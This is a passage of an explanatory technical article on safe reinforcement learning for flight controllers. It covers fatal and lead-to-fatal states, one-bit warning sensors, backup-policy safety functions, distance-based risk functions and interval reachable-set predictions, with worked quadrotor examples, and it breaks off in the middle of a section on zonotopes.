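# Risk-based safety constraints for learning flight controllers when the safe region is not fully known

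## Why a learning aircraft may not know its safe limits

A learning controller is a flight controller that changes its own control law using data gathered in simulation or in flight. Most learning controllers use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and comes to favour those that score well. Conventional flight control relies largely on linear models that engineers tune separately for each part of the operating range. Feith (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, describes how conventional control performs worse when damage, faults or modelling errors make the real aircraft differ from the model. Aviation engineers want controllers that keep learning because they could adapt to the actual aircraft. But these controllers learn by trying actions, and some of the actions they might try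 would destroy the aircraft.

### Learning by trial and error

The *state* is the list of quantities that describe the aircraft at one moment, such as its position, speed, attitude (orientation) and angular rates. An *action* is a command to the motors or control surfaces, or to a lower-level controller that drives them. The *reward* is the number the program receives after each action, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action for every state. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, working at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), put these together in the standard way, as a Markov decision process: the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one that maximises

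J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

the expected sum of all future rewards r, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a current example for a drone. The state includes the drone's attitude and its present and target altitude, and the policy issues commands 100 times a second. The reward adds up terms for progress towards the goal, safety, restrained control and how the flight ends. Two of these terms discourage the drone from going outside preset limits on speed and height, but do not prevent it from doing so. The attitude commands, however, have fixed bounds because an aggressive manoeuvre can end in loss of control.

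Before rewards can guide a controller, it has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it has no record of. One common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-scoring action otherwise. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this may mean constant crashes on a helicopter, especially when random actions are frequent. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needed over 130,000 simulated episodes to learn to hover. Each episode lasted 170 seconds unless the vehicle reached the ground first. If every episode had run its full length, training would have taken about 256 days of flying.

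The safety margin can also be very thin. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) trains policies on a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Random variation is harmless when it raises and lowers both thrusts together, but the same variation applied to each thrust separately breaks the attitude limit within a few 0.05-second steps, because the craft is far easier to spin than to lift.

Most engineers therefore train the policy in simulation and freeze it before the first real flight. Crashes during training then happen in software, but the policy is only as good as the simulator. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that controllers trained in idealised simulations often fail catastrophically on hardware. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, argue that a frozen policy has to fly with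 wide safety margins because it cannot respond to changes after training. Their own quadrotor keeps learning in the air, and its peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. They also observe that near the limits of stability even a minor deviation can cause a crash. The most useful learning therefore happens close to a boundary that someone has to specify.

### The flight envelope of a small aircraft

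Pilots often use "flight envelope" for a chart of airspeed against load factor, the multiple of its own weight that the airframe has to carry. *Monte-Carlo Simulation-based Quadrotor Flight Envelope Prediction* (Kaneko, 2022) defines the term more broadly, as the region of state space in which the aircraft can operate safely. This region is the overlap of three envelopes. The dynamic envelope contains the states in which the aircraft remains controllable, the structural envelope contains those that the airframe and its load can withstand, and the environmental envelope contains those in which the aircraft is clear of terrain, walls and other aircraft.

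More exactly, the dynamic envelope contains every state that the aircraft can reach within a time T from a set of trim states, and from which it can get back to that set within T. Trim states are those the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as steady hover. A state that the aircraft can reach but cannot return from in that time lies outside the envelope, even if the flight looks calm at that moment.

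For airliners, engineers work out such limits before operation, using wind-tunnel tests, flight tests and detailed computation. Small drones have had much less of this testing and analysis, although Kaneko considers them more prone to loss of control because multirotors are inherently unstable. Their limits are also hard to compute. The most popular method, which solves for the boundary on a grid, becomes impractical beyond about four state variables, and a quadrotor model restricted to forward and vertical motion already has six once it includes the motors' response.

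The model used in the computation is also uncertain. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) write the true turning moments on a small fixed-wing aircraft as a nominal part plus two errors. One error is present whatever the control surfaces do, and the other grows with their deflection. The second error is a safety problem because a command meant to recover the aircraft may have less effect than the model predicts. Raguse and colleagues assume finite bounds on the combined error and on how fast it changes, so a designer needs some basis for setting those bounds.

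The errors also change over time. A parcel under the frame adds mass and resistance to rotation, which is partly why Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, tested their drone with extra payloads as well as in wind. Ren and colleagues also cite hardware wear and a draining battery. Damage can change the shape of the envelope mid-flight.

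Kaneko treats the structural and environmental limits as generally well known and easy to quantify. This is fair for an airliner on a charted route, but much less so for a drone in an unmapped building or forest, where obstacles such as a cable across a corridor are not in any database.

A learning controller is uncertain about both where the dangerous states are and how the aircraft will move, and these uncertainties call for different remedies. A perfect map of the room does not help much if the aircraft's stopping distance is unknown, and a perfect model of the aircraft does not prevent a collision with a wall missing from the map. A payload affects only how the aircraft moves, while an uncharted obstacle affects only where the dangerous states are. Structural damage can affect both, by lowering the loads the airframe survives and weakening the controls that limit those loads.

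### Fatal states and states that lead to them

A *fatal state* is one that counts as an unacceptable failure. Mannucci and colleagues define a function F that equals 1 for fatal states and 0 for all others. The category is deliberately broad and includes crashes, empty batteries and injuries to bystanders. The aircraft must avoid all fatal states, whatever reward it could reach by passing through them.

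Avoiding fatal states one step at a time is not enough, because aircraft have momentum. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. To stop in time, it would have to brake at nearly twenty times the acceleration of gravity, and it cannot turn in that distance either, so a collision is already inevitable. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, introduced the general concept for robots of a state from which a collision eventually follows, whichever trajectory the robot takes. Mannucci and colleagues extend the concept from collisions to every kind of fatal state, using the term *lead-to-fatal states*.

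The number of such states depends mostly on speed. An aircraft that flies straight at speed v and can brake at no more than a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it cannot swerve, every state closer to the wall than that is lead-to-fatal. Doubling the speed makes this zone four times as deep, and at zero speed it shrinks to the wall itself. The type of aircraft also matters. In LaValle's example, a small airplane flies into a cave of winding corridors. Unlike a quadrotor, which could hover and back out, the airplane cannot stop in the air, so the whole cave may be lead-to-fatal, along with the part of the open sky from which the airplane can no longer avoid the entrance.

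Mannucci and colleagues point out that a sensor can detect a nearby wall, but not that the aircraft is already flying too fast to avoid it. That depends on both the wall and the aircraft's dynamics, which are both unknowns. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately which states belong to the region for general systems, so a controller has to work from an estimate.

### Known and unknown, safe and fatal

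A state's effect on the aircraft is separate from whether the controller has experienced that state. García and Fernández define experience using a memory of the states the controller has visited, each stored with the action it took there. A new state is *known* if its distance to the nearest remembered state is at most a threshold θ, and *unknown* otherwise. A safe starting policy fills the memory first, and they assume that the known region then contains no fatal states.

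*Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022) classifies states by whether they are known and whether they are fatal. The *safe state space* contains the states that are both known and non-fatal, and the *fatal state space* contains all fatal states, visited or not. The remaining states are harmless, but the aircraft has not yet visited them, so the controller has no evidence that they are safe. This group is usually large at the start. A method that forbids many of these states is conservative, which protects the aircraft but also prevents it from learning.

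Taken literally, the definition would count a state as safe even if the aircraft passed through it half a second before crashing, because the state is known and not itself fatal, although the aircraft could no longer avoid the crash. A controller needs the *safe operating region*, the set of states from which the aircraft can keep avoiding fatal states. To show that a visited state belongs to this region, there must also be some reason to believe that the aircraft could have kept flying from there.

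### Why a penalty does not prevent the first crash

A large negative reward for crashing does not keep a controller without prior knowledge from crashing while it learns, because the reward comes after the action. The controller has to reach a bad state to learn that it is bad, which García and Fernández describe as a general property of random exploration. In simulation this takes some computing time, and the penalty eventually works. But a real aircraft may not survive the crash, and Feith notes that further learning from a fatal state may be impossible.

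Rewards can mislead a learning controller even before a crash. This is easy to check in a small gas turbine simulation from *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008). More fuel earns more reward but also increases a damaging vibration. The fuel setting ranges from 0 to 1, and the controller can change it by at most 0.05 per step. The vibration at the next step is the current vibration multiplied by twice the new fuel setting, but it never falls below a small minimum. A reward below −1 counts as fatal.

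In the simulation, a state with a fuel setting of 0.9 and a vibration of 1 gives a reward of about 3.2, which is close to the maximum. A controller that judged states by their immediate reward would therefore rate it among the best it had found. But even if the controller takes the most cautious action and cuts the fuel at every step, the vibration grows from 1 to 8.9 over six steps, and the reward drops to about −1.7 at the sixth. No other sequence of actions does better. Hans and colleagues call such a state *supercritical*, meaning that no policy starting from it can guarantee that nothing fatal will happen.

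A larger penalty does not solve this, because the controller must still incur it at least once to learn from it, and even one such failure is too many on an aircraft. The controller needs safety information from another source beforehand. García and Fernández take it from an existing controller that flies safely but not very well. Hans and colleagues use a *backup policy* that returns the system to familiar states. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues at TU Delft aimed to use less prior knowledge. Their 2018 paper, *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, presents SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), which does not need a global rule, set in advance, for which states are safe. It relies on intervals that should contain the true dynamics and on a limited ability to detect approaching danger.

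### A quadrotor in a room

The 2016 paper by Mannucci and colleagues contains a simulated task small enough to follow by hand. A quadrotor flies in a square room and must not hit the walls. Its state has five parts: two position coordinates, speed, heading, and a pitch setting that is forward, neutral or backward. Height does not affect the task. At each step the controller picks one of five actions: pitch forward, pitch back, turn clockwise, turn counter-clockwise, or do nothing.

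| Part of the task | Value |
|---|---|
| Room | 10 m by 10 m |
| Start | centre of the room, random heading, 0.4 to 0.6 m/s |
| Speed limit | 1.2 m/s, forwards or backwards |
| Acceleration when pitched | somewhere between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s² |
| Turning rate | somewhere between π/4 and π/3 rad/s (45° to 60° per second) |
| Time step | 0.5 s |
| Wall warning | on within 2.5 m of any wall |
| Failure | hitting a wall or exceeding the speed limit |
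| Success | 300 steps (150 s) without failure |

The controller has incomplete information about where the fatal states are and how the aircraft will move. Its information about the fatal states comes from a single on-or-off warning that does not indicate direction. The warning is off only in the central 5 m by 5 m, a quarter of the floor. For each episode, the simulation draws the aircraft's true acceleration and turning rate at random from within their ranges, and the controller has only the ranges.

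The controller predicts its motion on a grid of 480,000 cells that ends at the walls, and it discards any action that might carry the quadrotor off the grid. The grid therefore gives the controller some information about the walls before the first warning, which makes the first unknown less severe.

The second unknown is serious because it affects whether the quadrotor can brake in time. From full speed, it needs 1.2 m to stop if its acceleration is at the top of the range and 3.0 m if at the bottom. With the lowest acceleration, a warning at 2.5 m comes too late for the quadrotor to brake, so it has to turn. A quarter turn at full speed carries it between 1.15 and 1.53 m closer to the wall.

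The quadrotor might instead be 1.4 m from a wall, away from the corners, with neutral pitch and heading straight at it at 1.2 m/s. The most capable quadrotor the ranges allow turns away with room to spare, but the least capable one hits the wall whatever it does. The position, speed and warning are identical, so whether the state is lead-to-fatal depends on two numbers that the controller does not have.

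The controller can repeat four steps every half second. First, the warning function signals whether there is danger within 2.5 m. Second, a bounding model uses the ranges for acceleration and turning rate to predict the set of states that each candidate action could lead to. Third, the controller compares those sets and selects an action. Fourth, after the quadrotor moves, the controller adds the new state and the new warning to the record, so the next decision starts from a slightly larger known region.

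## Warnings from sensors and other signals of risk

Every half second, the quadrotor in the room receives a wall warning signal that is either on or off. Mannucci and colleagues call the ability to detect danger *risk perception* and describe it with a *warning function* W. W(s) equals 1 if the aircraft detects danger within a known neighbourhood of its state s, and 0 otherwise. The controller starts with the extent of this neighbourhood but not the values of W, so it has to enter a state to observe whether the warning is on there.

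This bit can come from many kinds of source. On the quadrotor, it comes from range sensors. Mannucci and colleagues also simulate a fixed-wing aircraft that flies at 300 feet per second and has to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude. Its warning comes on within 30 feet of either altitude limit or within 6° of the limits on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the wing stalls if that angle is too large. The definition also allows expert input, such as a safety pilot pressing a switch, but people are an impractical source during long training. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) uses automatic controllers as teachers because a learning program may consult its teacher every few seconds for hours.

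### What silence and a warning imply

Suppose the sensor never errs, and let N(s) be the neighbourhood it covers from state s. As before, F equals 1 for fatal states and 0 for all others. Then:

W(s) = 0 means that F(s′) = 0 for every state s′ in N(s).

W(s) = 1 means that F(s′) = 1 for at least one state s′ in N(s).

A silent reading is more informative than a warning because it shows that the whole neighbourhood is safe, while a warning shows only that something in it is fatal. In Mannucci and colleagues' grid, the controller marks cells as safe after a silent reading only if they lie entirely within range. After a warning, it marks as suspect every cell that lies even partly within range, unless it already has evidence about that cell. Their operative metric then turns these marks into scores for ranking actions.

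A single warning gives little information about where the danger is. In one short flight, the quadrotor flies straight at the east wall at 1.2 m/s. The warning is off at 2.6 m from the wall and on at the next reading, at 2.0 m. The warning alone places the danger anywhere within 2.5 m of the aircraft, a circle of 19.6 m². The earlier reading, with no warning, rules out most of that circle and leaves a crescent of about 3.0 m², which is 0.6 m thick straight ahead and thinner towards the sides. Together, the readings give a fair estimate of the distance to the danger, but its direction is still very uncertain because the crescent stretches slightly more than halfway round the aircraft.

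The controller can safely rule out parts of the crescent only by flying the quadrotor where the warning is off. If the warning is on in two places, the controller cannot conclude that the danger lies where the two circles overlap, because each warning may have its own cause. Near a corner, for example, the east wall may trigger one and the north wall the other.

However, the absence of a warning does not rule out lead-to-fatal states. When the aircraft is 2.6 m from the wall, a reading with no warning clears a point 2.1 m ahead, only 0.5 m from the wall, regardless of the aircraft's possible speed and heading there. If a controller treats cleared cells as its safe operating region, that region will therefore include states from which the aircraft cannot recover, such as being at that point at full speed and heading straight for the wall.

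### Warning range against stopping and turning distance

Whether a warning comes in time depends on what the aircraft does next. With the weakest deceleration in its range, 0.24 m/s², the quadrotor cannot brake in time from full speed, but it can from a slightly lower speed. Braking alone is enough if v²/(2a) is no more than the warning range r, which gives

v ≤ √(2ar) = √(2 × 0.24 × 2.5) ≈ 1.1 m/s.

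Above that speed, the quadrotor has to turn. A quarter turn at speed v and the slowest turn rate, π/4 rad/s, brings it v/(π/4) closer to the wall. This distance grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square, so below about 0.6 m/s the least capable quadrotor needs less room to brake than to turn.

These figures assume that the manoeuvre starts exactly at the warning line. In the simulation, the quadrotor may cross the line just after one reading and fly on for almost half a second before the next. Braking may start even later, because a quadrotor pitched forward needs two commands to pitch backward, passing through neutral on the way. With a delay τ, braking requires vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ r.

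| Delay | Highest speed at which braking is enough | Distance used by a quarter turn from 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 m/s | 1.53 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.98 m/s | 2.13 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.88 m/s | 2.73 m |

With a delay of more than about 0.8 seconds, the least capable quadrotor can no longer turn away from the wall at full speed.

Corners are harder because turning away from one wall can take the aircraft into another. If the quadrotor flies diagonally into a corner, it is 2.5 m from both walls when the warning comes on. Whichever way it turns, it moves 2.6 m towards one of them before moving away, so it hits that wall. Braking in a straight line works, because the corner is 3.5 m away along the diagonal and stopping takes 3.0 m. With a half-second delay, however, stopping takes 3.6 m, and braking fails too. Braking while turning reduces the distance moved towards the wall from 2.6 m to about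 2.0 m. In the simulated flights of Mannucci and colleagues, the quadrotor usually steered away from walls but sometimes reversed instead, for example when it was heading for a corner.

A longer warning range would give the quadrotor more time to stop, but the warning would be on in more of the room. Stopping from full speed after a half-second delay would require a range of 3.6 m, which would leave the warning off in only 8% of the floor area, compared with 25% at present. In a small room, a one-bit warning cannot both come early and distinguish safe places from dangerous ones. A sensor that reports the measured distance avoids much of this conflict, because the controller can compare that distance with its current speed.

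For the fixed-wing aircraft, most of the delay comes from the aircraft itself. The elevator first changes the pitch rate, which changes the angle of attack, then the direction of flight and finally the altitude. In a 4° descent, the aircraft loses 21 feet per second, so the 30-foot warning comes about 1.4 seconds before the aircraft reaches the limit. This warning is of little use if the controller does not predict far enough ahead to account for the benefit of acting on it. The controller compared commands lasting at most half a second, and most of the simulated flights failed.

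### A safety function based on the worst reward to come

A graded signal can show how close an action comes to failure. Hans and colleagues define a *safety function* that rates an action by the lowest reward the system would receive if it took that action and then followed its backup policy. In their gas turbine simulation, a reward below −1 is fatal, so an action counts as safe if its rating is −1 or higher.

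The supercritical state described earlier, with a fuel setting of 0.9 and a vibration of 1, shows what this adds to the immediate reward. The backup policy cuts the fuel whenever it is above 0.4. If the controller cuts the fuel in that state, the rating is −2.8. With a vibration of 0.5 instead, the next reward is almost the same, but the rating is 0.06. At this fuel setting, cutting the fuel comes too late if the vibration is above about 0.73.

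Here one can calculate the ratings exactly because the equations are known, but on a real system the controller has to learn the ratings. Hans and colleagues record the lowest reward that followed each action during exploration and fit a quadratic function of fuel and vibration to the nearby records, so that the controller can estimate ratings for actions it has not tried. But as long as exploration succeeds, no recorded reward is below −1, so the controller has to extrapolate to recognise the actions it must avoid. Hans and colleagues leave the error of these estimates as an open question. The error matters for an aircraft because an estimate that is slightly too high near the limit can lead the controller to choose a fatal action.

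The rating also depends on the backup policy. Hans and colleagues tried one they wrote themselves and one the program learned from a teacher's record of 324 steps. Exploration was safe with both and covered much of the state space. But the learned policy was weaker, which lowered the ratings, so the controller rejected some actions earlier than necessary and explored a smaller region. A low rating may therefore mean only that the backup policy is poor and that a better one could have recovered.

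Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*. They first train a backup policy to make evasive movements from arbitrary starting states. While the robot learns another task, they use this policy to estimate the risk of a collision and to supply an alternative action if the estimate is too high. As in the gas turbine, the risk estimate and the alternative action come from the same policy, so a weakness in that policy affects both.

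### Risk as distance from known states

García and Fernández need neither a range sensor nor a rating of future rewards. Their *risk function* measures only how far the current state is from the states in the controller's memory. If d is the distance to the nearest remembered state and θ the threshold that separates known from unknown states, the original function is a step:

risk = 0 if d < θ, and 1 otherwise.

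When the risk is 1, the controller takes its teacher's action instead of its own. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states in a run flown by the teacher, so a state counts as known if it is within about one typical step of a remembered one. If θ is too large, the controller treats unknown states as known and may damage the aircraft.

The step function can also call for help too late. In the 2019 paper, García and Fernández give the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it enters an unknown state, so that the teacher can no longer save it. They therefore replace the step with a curve that starts to rise while the state is still known:

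risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d/θ − 1) − 1)).

The number k sets how steep the curve is, and the final −1 shifts it to the left, towards smaller distances. (The sign in the printed formula shifts it to the right, but the paper's description and results both fit a shift to the left.) The controller takes the teacher's action with probability equal to the risk. Otherwise it explores by taking the remembered action with a small random change.

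| Distance to nearest known state | Step | k = 1 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 0.5θ | 0 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| θ | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5θ | 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

With k = 1, the controller uses the teacher half the time, even in a state that exactly matches one in its memory. With k = 12, the curve is close to the original step function.

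García and Fernández tested both versions on a simulated helicopter from a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. It had to hover near a fixed point in varying wind for 6,000 steps, with twelve state variables and four controls. A crash meant drifting more than 20 m away, moving faster than 5 m/s along any axis, tilting more than 30° from the target attitude or spinning too fast. With the step function, the helicopter did not crash at low exploration settings, but it hovered poorly. At a higher setting, it hovered almost optimally but crashed occasionally. With the curve at the same higher setting, it did not crash for k = 1, 3 or 6, and at k = 6 it hovered about as well as with the step function. At k = 12, it crashed again.

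With k = 12, the shift to the left reduced the number of unknown states in which the controller took exploratory actions from about 122 to 47 per episode. But it also raised the number of known states in which the controller turned to the teacher unnecessarily from 483 to 739. The designer therefore has to trade missed dangers against false alarms here as well, although both counts are based on whether states were unfamiliar, not whether they were dangerous.

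These are averages over ten runs in one simulator, and they depend on a good teacher. When García and Fernández used a teacher that sometimes crashed the helicopter, the curve still reduced crashes but did not prevent them all. The test is good evidence that a gradual signal works better than a sudden one when a competent teacher is available, but much weaker evidence that distance from known states measures danger.

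### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, García and Fernández describe the risk function as identifying the probability of ending in failure. But the formula contains only a distance, and they write in the main text that unknown states need not be dangerous. In an unknown state, the controller just has no remembered action to rely on. A risk of 0.7 is therefore not a calibrated probability of danger, and it does not mean that seven in ten such states end in a crash.

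An older definition of risk uses the probability of reaching a failure. But in García and Fernández's helicopter test, a program that used this definition had to learn the probability from crashes, and it began to avoid them only after about 3,000 episodes. The main advantage of distance from known states is that it is available from the first flight.

Known states can be dangerous too. García and Fernández also tested the step function on a simulated cart that had to keep a pole upright. At the start, some of the known states were already close to failure, so even small changes to the actions could tip the pole over. The helicopter's known states were far from any crash limit from the beginning. The step function gave a risk of 0 in both cases.

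The aircraft may also change while the memory stays the same. In a simulated parking task, the controller had learned a policy that did not crash the car at low exploration settings. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the steering, the car hit the wall repeatedly, even with exploration turned off and the same remembered states. A worn motor or a new payload could have a similar effect on an aircraft, because it changes the results of an action without changing how familiar the current state looks.

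Disagreement between models is another way to measure unfamiliarity. An engineer trains several models on the same flight data, giving each different initial settings or a different sample of the data, and each model predicts the result of the proposed action. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce than where they are plentiful. The controller can use this spread as a risk signal, and some safety filters keep the aircraft out of regions where the spread is large.

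Disagreement between models can be large when the quadrotor is safe and absent when it is about to crash. Suppose that one model assumes the lowest acceleration in the range and another the highest. In the middle of the room, the quadrotor is flying at 1.2 m/s and pitches back to slow down. After two seconds, the models disagree about its position by 0.72 m, but the nearest wall is several metres away, so both outcomes are harmless. If the quadrotor is instead half a metre from the wall and flying straight at it at the same speed with neutral pitch, neither model predicts any acceleration. Both therefore predict that it will travel 0.6 m in the next half second, which is far enough to hit the wall.

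Models can also agree because they share an error. If none of the training flights carried a payload, every model may underestimate the stopping distance of an aircraft that carries one. When the models disagree, the controller has good reason to be careful with its predictions, but it also needs information about where the fatal states are.

### Missed obstacles, false alarms and delay

Real sensors can fail to warn of danger within range (a *miss*) or warn when there is none (a *false alarm*). A false alarm may send the aircraft on a detour or make a method more conservative, while a miss can destroy the aircraft.

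At full speed, the quadrotor covers 0.6 m between readings. Its slowest quarter turn takes 1.53 m. Without misses, its first reading inside the warning range comes between 1.9 and 2.5 m from the wall, which leaves enough room to turn. If it misses that reading, the next comes between 1.3 and 1.9 m, and the quadrotor hits the wall in about two out of five cases, depending on where the readings fall. If it misses two readings in a row, it always hits the wall. A 2.5 m range therefore leaves little room for error, although these figures are for the least capable quadrotor flying straight at a wall.

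More frequent readings reduce the danger from random misses, but they help little with an obstacle that the sensor cannot detect. An optical sensor may miss a glass door at every reading because light passes through the glass, and it may miss a cable that is too thin for it to resolve. Repeated readings without a warning then add little evidence that the path is clear.

Mannucci and colleagues store warnings in a way that makes it worse when the sensor misses a danger. After a warning, their controller marks as suspect only the cells it has no evidence about yet. If an earlier silent reading, meaning one with no warning, marked a cell as safe, the cell stays marked safe even if every later reading there warns of danger. A false alarm lasts only until a silent reading covers the cell. This is the right rule for a sensor that never errs, because silence then proves that a cell is safe, while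 a warning does not prove that any particular cell is fatal. With a real sensor, the rule corrects false alarms, which are harmless, but not missed dangers. A designer could require several silent readings before the controller clears a cell, or let repeated warnings reopen it. Either change would slow exploration.

Noise in the measured distance is easier to allow for, provided it has a limit. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, a designer can count on only 2.2 m of the 2.5 m range. With no delay, the highest speed from which the vehicle can brake in time then falls from 1.10 to 1.03 m/s. The controller should also treat only the area within 2.2 m as safe when the sensor gives no warning, and treat the area within 2.8 m as possibly unsafe when it does.

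A sensor reading can also become outdated. Mannucci and colleagues assume that W and F do not change over time, which is reasonable for the walls of a room but not for people or other aircraft in it. A person just outside the 2.5 m sensor range who walks towards the quadrotor at 1.5 m/s covers that distance in under two seconds. In a shared space, the controller therefore has to shrink the area it considers safe after a reading without a warning, and soon discard that area entirely.

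Some dangers produce no warning because nothing on board measures them. A small drone may have no sensor for angle of attack or for a crack in one of its arms. The wall warning in the simulated room does not cover the speed limit either, so the controller can stay within that limit only because it is given the limit in advance.

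## Predicting flight with bounded uncertainty

A warning describes the surroundings of the aircraft's present state. To choose between braking and turning, the controller also has to predict where each action would take the aircraft. A *bounding model* gives a set of next states for each action, and the controller can reject an action if any state in the set is unacceptable. If the controller used only a best guess for the quadrotor's acceleration and turning rate, it would underestimate the stopping distance whenever it guessed the acceleration too high.

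### From uncertain parameters to a set of states

An ordinary model gives the next state as f(s, u, p), where s is the present state, u the action and p the parameters of the aircraft, such as its acceleration when pitched. If the controller knows only that p lies somewhere in a range P, it has to apply f to every value in P. After one step it is also unsure of the state, so it has to do this for every state the aircraft might be in:

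Sₖ₊₁ = { f(s, u, p) : s in Sₖ, p in P }.

S₀ contains only the present state, and each later Sₖ is a *reachable set*, which contains all the states the aircraft could be in after k steps. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) notes that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finite time whether the system can reach a given state. Engineers therefore usually compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that contains the exact one. If the larger set contains no fatal states, the aircraft will avoid them, provided that p lies in P. If it contains a fatal state, the aircraft may or may not be in danger.

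Mannucci and colleagues use the *interval form*, which keeps one lower and one upper limit for each state variable. Suppose the quadrotor starts at rest and accelerates forward, and ignore the delay while it pitches. If its speed is between v⁻ and v⁺ and its distance from the start between x⁻ and x⁺, then after a step of length Δt

the speed is between v⁻ + 0.24Δt and v⁺ + 0.6Δt, and

the distance is between x⁻ + v⁻Δt + 0.12Δt² and x⁺ + v⁺Δt + 0.3Δt².

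With half-second steps this gives:

| Steps | Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Width of distance interval (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.075 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.24 to 0.60 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.36 to 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.675 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.48 to 1.20 | 0.48 to 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.60 to 1.50 | 0.75 to 1.875 | 1.125 |

After five steps, the speed interval reaches 1.5 m/s, which is above the limit of 1.2 m/s, so the controller has to reject the command. But the aircraft would actually break the limit only if its acceleration were above 0.48 m/s². If all values in the range are equally likely, the rejected command is harmless in two cases out of three. Rejecting it does little harm here, because the controller can still speed up by choosing a three-step command. It compares constant commands lasting three to five steps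 and carries out only the first step of the one it chooses before predicting again.

### Why the predicted sets grow

Part of the growth in the table reflects real uncertainty. The width of the distance interval increases with the square of time, so it would be 4.5 m after five seconds of acceleration, almost half the width of the room. But the calculation can also add states that no aircraft in the range could reach.

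Suppose the quadrotor accelerates from rest for three steps and then brakes for three, again with no pitch delay. Its true acceleration is unknown but constant throughout the episode, and it brakes as strongly as it accelerates, so it stops after travelling between 0.54 and 1.35 m. The interval calculation applies the full range of accelerations again at every step, so it includes cases such as accelerating at 0.6 m/s² but braking at only 0.24 m/s². It predicts a distance between 0.135 and 1.755 m, which is twice as wide as the true range, and a final speed between −0.54 and 0.54 m/s.

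Rotation causes another loss of accuracy, the *wrapping effect*. If the true set is a square and the dynamics rotate it by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the controller continues with that box, another 45° rotation doubles the area again, although the true set has not grown. This can happen when an aircraft oscillates, because the oscillation rotates the set of possible angles and angular rates. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) notes that one often has to split boxes to reduce the effect, which adds more sets to compute.

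Curved flight adds an error of its own, because the quadrotor's motion towards a wall depends on the cosine of its heading. Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, describe a widely used rule for such functions, the *mean value extension*:

f(X) ⊆ f(c) + f′(X)·(X − c).

Here X is an interval, c a point in it, such as the midpoint, and f′(X) an interval that contains every slope of f over X. Suppose the quadrotor, flying at 1.2 m/s, has been turning for 1.5 seconds. Its heading has changed by between 67.5° and 90°, so its speed in the original direction is between 0 and 0.46 m/s. The rule gives a very close interval, −0.002 to 0.47 m/s. If the heading could have changed by between 0° and 90°, the true interval would be 0 to 1.2 m/s, but the rule would give −0.09 to 1.79 m/s. A wide set therefore tends to make the next prediction less accurate.

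The grid used by Mannucci and colleagues enlarges the predicted set further. Each cell is 0.5 m wide and spans 0.12 m/s of speed, and the controller includes every cell that the predicted set touches. Suppose the quadrotor starts in the cell from 0 to 0.5 m and 0 to 0.12 m/s and accelerates along one axis. After three steps, the predicted cells extend to 2 m and 1.2 m/s, whereas the direct calculation from rest gave 0.675 m and 0.90 m/s. A fourth step would leave the grid, so the controller would reject a four-step command that the interval calculation barely allows. Smaller cells would reduce this error, but the grid would need many more of them.

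Mannucci and colleagues limit the number of prediction steps because predictions become less useful further ahead. They also set a minimum because slow variables take time to respond. In a typical simulated fixed-wing flight, the aircraft gradually lost altitude, and the controller did not correct this because every state predicted for the next half second was safe. After about 13.5 seconds, no available command was safe, and the flight soon failed. Longer predictions would show the danger earlier but would also make the controller reject more harmless actions.

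### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

The shape of the predicted set affects both how tightly it fits and how long it takes to compute. Intervals for all state variables form a box with sides parallel to the axes. An *ellipsoid* is a stretched ball with centre c, where a matrix Q describes its size and orientation:

{ x : (x − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1 }.

A *zonotope* consists of a centre c and several vectors g₁ to gₚ, its *generators*, each of which can be scaled independently:

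{ c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₚgₚ : every ξᵢ is between −1 and 1 }.

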